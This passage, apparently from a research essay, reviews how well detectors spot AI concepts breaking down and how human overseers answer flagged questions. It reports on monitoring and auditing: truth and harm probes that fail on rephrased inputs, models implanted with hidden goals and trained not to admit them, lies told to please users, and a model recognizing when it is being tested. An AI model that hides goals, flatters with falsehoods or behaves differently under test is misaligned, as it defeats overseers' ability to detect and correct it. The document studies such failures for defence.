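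The transfer from facts to ethics makes the label "truth" doubtful, even though it looks promising. A direction that separates both true from false and ethical from unethical may represent something broader than truth, such as what people generally accept, and the examples fit either description.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so they share some direction. But when Ying and colleagues steered the model along such a general direction, its answers got slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement improved them. A model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to choose its answers.

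To predict where a probe would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weights of two probes, w_A and w_B, using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the new data. This explained 98% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. The close fit is therefore less surprising than it looks, since w_B came from a probe that had learned from labels in the new data and separated them almost perfectly.

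A detector won't have those labels, but it could apply the same formula to two probes trained on different kinds of familiar case. If their scores used to correlate strongly but don't on new inputs, the probes have started to disagree, as the injury and objection probes did on the tattoo. The signal would still miss cases where both probes fail in the same way, which might include lies told to please the user.

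### Probes for harm

Probes for harm, a value concept, have done worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from everyday instructions, then tested them on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent when the harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions set.

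| Model | Held-out requests from the training sets | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified more than 99% of the new harmful requests as harmless. With a different training set, the same model's probe reached accuracies of only 13.0% and 16.7%.

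Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests but keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been almost perfect on the originals correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. When they also rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained threatening words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

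These experiments are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. They don't show that the models lack a concept of harm, because the probes may have learned an easier cue. More varied training data might help, as it did for truth probes.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate faults in the probe from faults in the model. They altered statements by adding typos, translating them or rearranging their words, and trained a new probe on each altered set. If true and false statements remained equally distinct inside the model, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. But the new probes did worse as the text became less like the model's training data, as measured by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the wording a low probability. The decline appeared in all four model families, even on questions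 the model had answered correctly in their original form.

A detector that relies on a probe losing confidence could therefore raise a false alarm over a few typos.

### Detecting an unusual way of reaching an answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's internal activity on trusted cases and flags activity that differs, whatever the reason, so it doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy "Alice" questions and then had to pick out the "Bob" questions from a harder set with new names.

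On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On other tasks, the results varied widely. For judging the sentiment of a text, the best AUROC was 0.76 with Mistral 7B and 0.74 with Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about city populations, it was 0.99 with Mistral and 0.58 with Llama. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 across the tasks for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. An earlier version of the test used only one name for each way of answering. Most scores were higher in that version, probably because the detectors were responding to the name.

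The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on the first group of questions and 0.790 on the second. The detectors were therefore picking up how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer was wrong. That could give an early warning, but it would also cause false alarms whenever an unusual method led to a sound judgement.

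Detection is also easier in this experiment than in real splintering, because training had given the models two distinct ways of answering. A model that stretches a concept may process the new case the same way it processes familiar ones.

### When each concept has its own unit

Developers build named concepts into a concept-bottleneck model. The model first predicts these concepts, such as "black" and "stripes", and then uses the predictions to choose a label, such as "zebra". A person can correct a wrong concept and the model can then update its label. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to these models when their inputs change.

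On noisy photographs of birds, the concept predictions became much less certain, so uncertainty could serve as a warning. Correcting the concepts worked less well. Many recent designs let information bypass the named concepts because the list is seldom complete. On noisy inputs, that extra information was abnormal and kept distorting the answer even after an expert had corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

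The remedy multiplies the extra information for each concept by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is the entropy of that prediction in bits. At p = 0.9 the entropy is about 0.47, so about 53% of the extra information remains, while at p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 and none remains. This scaling made corrections much more effective on altered inputs.

The method works only if the change makes the model uncertain about the named concepts. If a bottleneck had units for "clear" and "detailed" but none for "faithful", a misleading explanation could activate both units with full confidence. A human correction could also leave the model's judgement unchanged, which matters for any system that asks an overseer about a single concept.

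### Whether larger models sense a poor fit

Scale could plausibly improve these signals. People often argue in writing about whether a word applies, such as when a patient is dead or what counts as consent. A model that predicts such writing well has to represent the distinctions people draw, so it might also detect when a case fits a word badly.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic reported that features in its production model Sonnet had a depth, breadth and abstraction that a toy model's features lacked, and that some responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negated sentences depend more on the language model than on the probe. Johnston and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which unusual requests were easier to detect with larger models.

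The opposing argument is that a network may not represent a feature that training never made relevant. The agent that ran past the coin seems to have been an example. A language model has far broader training, so it very probably represents agreeing without understanding in some way. But that representation also has to influence the model's judgement. The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned many specific kinds of harm from general text, and that later training connected them to a general feature for harmful requests. If so, a kind of harm that training never connected to that feature could be represented in the model without affecting whether it refuses.

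Later training can also weaken a signal. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four kinds of true and false statements detected lies told to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

Direct comparisons of larger and smaller models are mostly discouraging. In Wang's experiments, models of about 70 billion parameters did no better overall than small ones. Haller and colleagues found that larger Llama models may be less robust to changes in wording, and Shani and colleagues found that a model's design mattered more than its size. Johnston's detectors did worse on the more capable of the two models, but that model had often learned the faulty rule less thoroughly, so there was less to detect.

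All the models in these comparisons were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and today's leading systems are far more capable. The results are a good reason not to assume that scale solves the problem, but they can't rule out richer representations in more capable models. A claim that a particular system has them should be supported by measurements on that system.

### What a convincing test would need

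Strange cases are usually rare in text and often hard to think through, so a signal of rarity or difficulty could be mistaken for a signal of stretching. A test for stretching of the concept "consent" would need cases in which strangeness, rarity and difficulty don't always occur together.

| Case | Rare wording | Hard to work out | Does the concept fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient hears the risks and agrees | No | No | Yes |
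| The same scene in archaic English | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same facts scattered over several records | No | Yes | Yes |
| A drowsy patient nods during the explanation | No | No | Borderline |
| A digital copy of the patient agrees for them | Often | Often | Unsettled |

The last case should have several versions, each paired with a typical case that has equal perplexity and on which the model makes about as many factual errors. A useful signal would be higher for the digital copy than for the archaic scene or the scattered records.

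Studies of factual statements show one way to build such cases. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes real places, places from well-known fiction and invented places such as "Norminsk". Places from well-known fiction are familiar even though claims about them have no real-world answer, so familiarity doesn't imply truth. For a related study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generated new names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that matched existing places. They still couldn't guarantee that every name was absent from the models' training data.

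The signal should also work on a concept that wasn't used to find it. Researchers might find it using "consent" and test it on "harm", much as Ferrando's features had to work for songs as well as athletes.

Finally, researchers would have to change the signal and see how the model's judgement changes. Raising it on a typical case should make the model ask or hedge, and suppressing it on the digital copy should make the model answer with more confidence. Equally large changes along random directions should have much less effect. Without this test, researchers couldn't rule out that the signal is like the general truth direction, which predicted the right answers but didn't help the model give them.

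## How to test a detector when the shifts are not known in advance

A benchmark for detectors can include only situations its makers have thought of, such as the digital copy of a patient in the proposed test for "consent". The most worrying situations are those in which a concept stops applying in a way nobody has anticipated. A good score on the benchmark is useful only if the detector also works in those situations.

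Labelling the examples can also be difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers testing deception detectors lack examples they can confidently label, because a model that states a falsehood may be trying to mislead someone, playing a role or just reacting to a cue from its training. A wrong answer about consent is ambiguous too, since the model may have applied the concept where it doesn't fit or misread the patient's records.

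### How knowledge of the test gets into a detector

A detector can do well on a benchmark because its developers already had information about the benchmark's shifts. This is called leakage, and tuning is a common source of it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) presents ODIN, a detector with two adjustable constants. Its developers chose the constants that worked best on part of an outlier dataset, a set of images that should be unfamiliar to the classifier. Constants tuned on one outlier dataset worked about as well on others, so the leakage probably did little harm in this case.

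Leakage does more harm when a detector has more to adjust. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted each detector twice, once on half of the outlier dataset later used to test it and once only on other outlier datasets. Both versions were tested on the same images. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over several networks.

| What the developers fitted | ImageNet, test dataset known | ImageNet, test dataset held out | CIFAR-100, test dataset known | CIFAR-100, test dataset held out |
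|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The most flexible of these detectors seemed to beat the untuned score by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but it was 6 points worse than that score on a dataset it had never seen. Testing it on new images from the same outlier dataset would not have exposed the problem, because a rule that recognizes a dataset also recognizes its other images. Results were more inflated when the detector could tell which known class an image resembled. Such a detector could learn, for example, that images near "hay" usually come from the outlier dataset.

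Tuning isn't always a mistake. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many developers do.

Choosing a threshold can also leak information about the test shifts. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each outlier dataset, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs.

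Some methods, such as D-BAT, also receive unlabelled examples of the shift. D-BAT did much worse when its unlabelled images showed the wrong things. A result that depends on such examples is evidence that a method can adapt to a known change, but weaker evidence that it would detect an unknown one.

Even a detector with nothing to tune can benefit from leakage if developers choose it for its benchmark score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 datasets of familiar images, using models that match images to written class names. The detectors' ranking reversed repeatedly from one dataset to another. Even the detector with the best worst-case result missed 89% of unfamiliar images on one dataset when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

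Reversals in which detector performs best have been traced to what the detectors' scores measure. Some scores measure how strongly an image matches its best class, and others measure how much better it matches that class than the rest. On photographs of bird species, a score of the first kind missed 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second kind missed 23%. On ImageNet, the second kind did better. A developer who picks the detector that did best on a benchmark is therefore assuming that the same kind of score will work best in the new setting.

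### Faults in the test itself

An outlier dataset may contain objects from the classes a classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets used as outliers for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species showed an object from an ImageNet class. Some of the overlap was in the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and some was accidental, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

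Mislabelled test images can penalize a better model. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network confidently recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, but the test counted its confidence as a miss. A weaker network overlooked the pole and got credit for being unsure. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images, the measured miss rate fell by more than half in some cases. They then built a new dataset, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images. A test of "consent" would need similar checks, and people would probably disagree about consent more often than about which objects are in a photograph.

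Rankings can also depend on details that researchers rarely report, such as the random seed used in training. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same image classifier ten times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.31 percentage points. But when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance varied by 50 points between seeds. Depending on the seed, this distance could be the best or the worst of the seven scores they tested.

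The choice of classes adds more randomness. Researchers often test a detector by treating some of a dataset's classes as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, then averaging the results over five such splits. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 1,000 splits and repeatedly drew five of them at random. On one dataset and measure, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of coming first.

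Sometimes a test result comes from the way the score is computed. Evidential deep learning trains a model to output an amount of evidence for each possible answer. A common novelty score, called vacuity, is K/S, where K is the number of possible answers and S is the total evidence plus K. With four answers and six units of evidence, vacuity is 4/10 = 0.40. Adding a fifth answer with no evidence raises it to 5/11, or about 0.45, even though the total evidence is unchanged.

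McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that published code similarly scored familiar questions with four possible answers and unfamiliar ones with five, although 99.5% of the questions in the affected unfamiliar sets had only four. The setting had spread through several projects. In a controlled test, adding an empty fifth answer to only the unfamiliar questions raised the AUROC from 0.581 to 0.851, while adding it to both sets left it unchanged at 0.581.

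A test without any of these faults can still measure the wrong thing. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 outlier datasets with two networks. The detectors ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting the network's errors. A benchmark for splintering should therefore score detectors on whether they detect wrong or unsettled judgements rather than unfamiliar inputs.

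### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many at which the detector would send people far too many questions. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same variance for sound cases and breakdowns, but with a higher mean for breakdowns. The AUROC then determines what fraction of breakdowns the detector misses at each false-alarm rate.

| AUROC | Misses with 5% false alarms | Misses with 1% | Misses with 0.1% |
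|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 42% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss half of the breakdowns if people can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of sound cases.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail completely on one kind of breakdown. Suppose a test contains ten equally common kinds, and a detector scores nine of them above every sound case but gives the tenth the same distribution of scores as sound cases. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a threshold that flags 5% of sound cases, it catches every case of the first nine kinds but misses 95% of the tenth.

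### Holding out whole families of shift

Developers can test how a detector handles unanticipated shifts by keeping entire kinds of shift out of its development. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a version of this with three datasets. The detector learns what is familiar from the first, sets its threshold using outliers from the second, and is tested on outliers from the third. The researchers repeated this for every combination of datasets. Tests with only two datasets had given overly optimistic results. Under the stricter test, the detectors of the time performed close to random guessing on larger, more realistic images.

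For value concepts, developers might set the threshold on cases where people agree to something without understanding it, then test on cases where people are injured without objecting. They should report the detector's performance on the worst family of cases as well as the average. This method assumes that the held-out families differ from the development families about as much as real surprises will, which is doubtful if the same few researchers wrote them all. Lee and Kang found that the inflation shrank as they fitted detectors on more outlier datasets, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of datasets.

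### Letting another team build the shifts

A separate team can design the shifts and keep them secret from the detector's developers. The SAIL-ON programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this with games. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the programme's Monopoly simulator, which lets evaluators change the game without telling the teams whose agents play it.

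A good test includes changes that look alike but have different consequences. In Monopoly, for example, a player has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it immediately. If Park Place turns lime green too, the two still form a pair and nothing important has changed. A detector that responds equally to both changes may be tracking only colour.

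*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports trials of 100 games, in which the evaluators introduced a change in one game and kept it for the rest. The paper's agent detected 75% to 90% of changes to attributes such as colour, but only 40% to 48% of new kinds of object and 32% to 52% of changes in how the game represented things. On the hardest representation changes, it won 82% of its games but detected only 32% of the changes, so doing well after a shift is poor evidence that an agent noticed it.

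Keeping the test shifts secret prevents developers from tuning the detector to them, but the evaluators can still only test shifts they can imagine. They also need new shifts for each round, because published results reveal something about the old ones.

A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from an honesty benchmark and asked what job their author probably had. It very often answered that the author was an AI researcher or engineer, but seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications. A detector might then respond to signs of a test instead of the breakdown, so testers should mix the hidden cases with ordinary ones and make them look as much like real use as possible.

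### Giving a model a known second goal

Another way to get reliable labels is to train a model to have a particular hidden goal or habit, then test whether a detector exposes it. The models trained to answer differently for "Alice" and "Bob" were a simple example. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. It used two methods to implant the behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it.

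An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many passages for the model to continue. The tool worked far better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, reaching 86.6% in one group. The gain was modest for models that had learned from demonstrations, and it largely disappeared when they also had the stronger training against confessing. A detector tested on only one kind of model could therefore look much better or worse than it is.

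Sheshadri and colleagues reserved 12 models, covering six behaviours, for developing their tools. This limits leakage, although the published results include some of those six behaviours.

To test a detector, researchers could deliberately train a model to treat any agreement as consent. They would know which concept they had tried to teach, but would still have to check that the model had learned it. The test also assumes that an implanted concept resembles one a model picks up by accident, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives reason to doubt. In 33 models given narrow additional training, the difference between their activations and the original model's clearly revealed the subject of that training. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Otherwise,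 a detector that reads activations could do well by finding traces of the implanting procedure.

### Waiting for later data

Developers can also freeze the detector and its threshold on a set date and test them only on cases that arise afterwards. For example, they could build a detector from hospital records up to 1966 and test it on records from 1968, after the first human heart transplant. Because the developers don't have to invent the shifts, the test can include ones they wouldn't have imagined.

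But this test is slow, and a year may pass with no breakdowns. Someone also has to review cases the detector did not flag, to find its misses. A language model has to be frozen on the same date, because later training could teach it about the change. Even then, the result applies to future shifts only if they resemble the recent ones.

### Counting misses at a fixed query budget

Any test of a detector should account for how many questions people can answer. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and its overseer can answer 20 questions. Developers would set one threshold that flags about 2% of ordinary cases, use it for every family of shift and report the share of breakdowns missed in each. They would also report the number of flags, because a new environment can push many scores over the threshold and produce more questions than the overseer can answer. The baseline is asking about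 a random 2% of cases, which would miss about 98% of the breakdowns.

This measure assumes that the developers know the budget and that one question can resolve a case. It also counts a breakdown as caught once the system asks, even if the overseer answers badly.

### What 300 successes can prove

Suppose a detector catches all 300 breakdowns in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

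p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a detector has no misses in 300 trials, we can have 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 1%. The bound after n trials without a miss is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Near-copies don't count as independent trials. If the 300 cases are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the detector always treats variations of an idea alike, the test has only ten independent trials. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

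Developers also have to choose the detector before they see the results. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. If developers test 20 such detectors and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one finishes without a miss is about 63%. Reporting only that detector's result would make the bound meaningless.

The bound applies only to breakdowns drawn the same way as the 300. If one in ten real breakdowns belongs to a family that the test left out, and the detector misses all of that family, the overall miss rate could be about 11% despite the perfect score. More trials of the same kind would never reveal these misses. A system that searches for high-scoring actions also selects cases differently from the testers, so even a bound from thousands of trials may not apply to the plans it chooses.

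## Whether people can answer the questions a detector sends them

Most tests of a detector count a breakdown as caught once the system asks a person about it. This makes sense only if the person can answer, as the mentors in the theorems and the simulated clients in the experiments could.

Armstrong distinguishes unexpressed preferences from undefined ones. One question can reveal an unexpressed preference, but an undefined preference is harder to deal with. Suppose a hospital's system asks a doctor whether a digital copy of a patient can agree to surgery on the patient's behalf. The doctor may never have thought about it, and her beliefs about consent may not settle it. She will probably answer anyway. Psychologists call a preference constructed if people form it while answering rather than report one they already had.

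The system receives a yes or a no in both cases, so it can easily mistake a view the doctor has just formed for a fact about her values. If it then discards every hypothesis that conflicts with her answer, the remaining hypotheses will agree and the warning will stop, even though the question may be no more settled than before.

### Words with no settled answer

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that words for things in the world have open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly people define such a word, some possible cases, perhaps remote ones, are always left undefined, with no right answer to whether the word applies. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's reason, that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which people will use a word. One of Waismann's examples is a gigantic cat. People can use the word "cat" correctly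 all their lives without ever deciding how large a cat could be.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't clearly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A system that asks people questions needs to separate them. Doctors who don't know whether a patient understood the risks can find out, but if they know all the facts about the digital copy and still can't say whether it can consent, more facts may not help.

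The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is debatable. He called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he added that nature and human invention continually produce unclear cases.

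Lon Fuller's reply to Hart shows that a detector can miss problems if it looks only for cases far from the core, which is where Hart's picture suggests looking. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer recounts, Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but probably nobody meant the rule to keep out memorials. A detector that measured only how well the word "vehicle" fits would raise no warning. An overseer asked "Is this a vehicle?" would correctly say yes, and the system might then have the memorial removed.

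Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, tested how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. The text of the rule had more influence than its purpose, but the rule's moral purpose did affect answers when conditions encouraged spontaneous judgements, and people kept closer to the text when conditions encouraged analysis. An overseer in a hurry and one with time to think may therefore answer the same question differently, without either having made an obvious mistake.

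### Changing one's own answer

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. For typical members, such as a chair as furniture, and for unrelated items, such as a cucumber as furniture, the students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. For borderline items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers, up to 22% of the time according to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

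A system could check whether an answer is stable by asking again later, but a single repeat would miss most unstable answers. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time, independently. Two answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 22% when p is about 0.87. Asking twice would therefore miss 78% of such cases, and even five answers would all be the same about half the time. People also remember their earlier answers, so real repeats would probably reveal even less instability.

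Unstable answers also make it risky to treat any single answer as final. The sorting machine that learned by elimination discarded a rule for good after one conflicting answer. If it asks three questions about borderline objects, and the supervisor gives her usual answer 87% of the time, there is about a 33% chance that it discards the rule that matches her usual judgement. If it instead treated each answer as 87% reliable, an answer would multiply the odds of a rule that predicted it, compared with one that didn't, by only about seven. Over many questions, that would correct occasional slips, provided the supervisor has a usual answer.

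Developers may be able to predict which questions will get unstable answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg had 24 other students rate how typical each item was of its category. Hampton reanalysed the data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that these ratings largely predicted how likely people were to accept an item as a member. Unfamiliar items accounted for some of the exceptions. People would probably have to supply such ratings, since the internal measure of typicality that researchers tried on language models matched human ratings poorly.

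### The cases an overseer saw before

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people keep a concept constant as its instances become rare. In the simplest of their seven studies, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students saw a constant mix, and their judgements hardly changed.

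Warning students that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the shift. In another study, the researchers told some students to answer consistently, and gave others the same instruction along with an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The shift remained in both groups. It was smallest on the researchers' statistical measure when money was offered, but larger with the instruction alone than with no instruction. Simply telling overseers to be consistent is therefore not a promising remedy.

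The effect also appeared with a value concept. The researchers had 84 students play members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. The students were making many quick decisions with nothing at stake, so experienced reviewers might shift less.

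The direction of the shift depends on the task. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of work, mostly on visual search, found the opposite. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, so they missed more targets.

A detector chooses which cases overseers see, so it can change their judgements without changing the wording of any question. If a system starts to produce fewer harmful answers, its overseers may start to call milder answers harmful, and the system would then learn a wider concept of harm from them. Two overseers whose detectors send them different mixes of cases might also disagree about the same answer.

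Developers could try to prevent this by adding old cases to keep the mix constant, since judgements stayed nearly constant when the mix did not change. But this would give the overseers many more cases to judge. If 6 in every 100 new cases are harmful and the overseers are used to half being harmful, the developers would have to add 88 old harmful cases to every 100 new ones.

### Firm answers that other people don't share

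An overseer can give the same answer every time and still be using a concept that few others share. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online. Each person was given one target, either an animal or an American politician, and chose which of two others was more similar to it, such as whether a whale or a penguin was more like a finch. There were 36 pairs, and each appeared twice.

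People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people agreed only 50% of the time on average, the same rate as coin tosses. The researchers used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions in the population. The chance that two people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, which asked 1,000 people questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar numbers of versions.

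These experiments measured what people associate with a word, so two people with different concepts of a finch might still agree about which birds are finches. The differences probably matter more when people extend a concept to something new, because they have to decide which similarities count.

People were also largely unaware of the differences. When Marti and colleagues asked how many people out of 100 would give the same answer, the typical guess was about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Guesses increased only when actual agreement was above about 80%. An overseer's belief that everyone would agree is therefore weak evidence that a question is settled.

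The 88% figure may overstate how stable the answers were, because both came from the same session. Even so, it shows that asking an overseer the same question again can reveal the lack of a stable view, but not whether a stable view is unusual, which requires other people's answers.

### Disagreement among annotators

The people who compare responses to train reward models often disagree too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. They disagreed about which was better in 39% of pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately, and 24% of 12,000 pairs showed such disagreement.

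The researchers then read samples of the disagreements to find the reasons for them. The table lists some common reasons, with a suggestion for what might settle each. A disagreement could have several reasons.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Asking the user what they meant |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% | Asking what this user prefers |
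| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Checking the facts |
| Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% | A decision about what to allow |

The labels are uncertain, since three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples. But over 75% of the annotators' disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so it would be wrong to treat most of them as random mistakes. Armstrong's distinction also needs to cover cases where each annotator has a clear preference but the group has none.

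The scores from ordinary reward models barely reflect these disagreements. One model, trained on combined 1-to-5 scores from HelpSteer2, predicted an average gap of 1.57 between two responses when annotators agreed about which was better, and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. A language model trained with such rewards would learn almost as strong a preference in the disputed cases as in the agreed ones.

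Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict each response's reward as a normal distribution, with a spread as well as an average. If the rewards of two responses differ by less than 0.5, the pair counts as a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Two pairs of responses could both have an average difference of zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other.

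| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference either way | Strong preference either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

Most people would have no preference between the two responses in the first row, but people would disagree sharply about which response in the second row is better. A model that predicted only the average preference would treat the two pairs alike.

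On MultiPref, this method detected strongly disputed pairs with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for an ordinary reward model trained on combined labels. Both chose the preferred response about 66% of the time, so the extra information did not reduce accuracy. The best result on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, from a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score. Both methods did better than guessing, but they would still miss many disputes. A wide spread also can't show whether people hold different settled preferences or are forming their answers on the spot.

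Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. In the same study, a language model picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. When it scored responses to unclear requests, those that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Training systems to do well with such a judge may teach them not to ask for clarification.

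### Better ways to ask

Questions work better when they ask the overseer to choose between concrete outcomes. "Should the truck stay in the park?" is a better question than "Is the truck a vehicle?" because the answer doesn't depend on how the overseer thinks the system will use the word. The wording can still matter. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a study that asked some participants which of two objects was the better example of a vehicle and others which was the worse violation, to compare the two wordings. Asking for a concrete choice also can't give people a preference they don't have. Marti's participants and the MultiPref annotators chose between two specific options and often disagreed.

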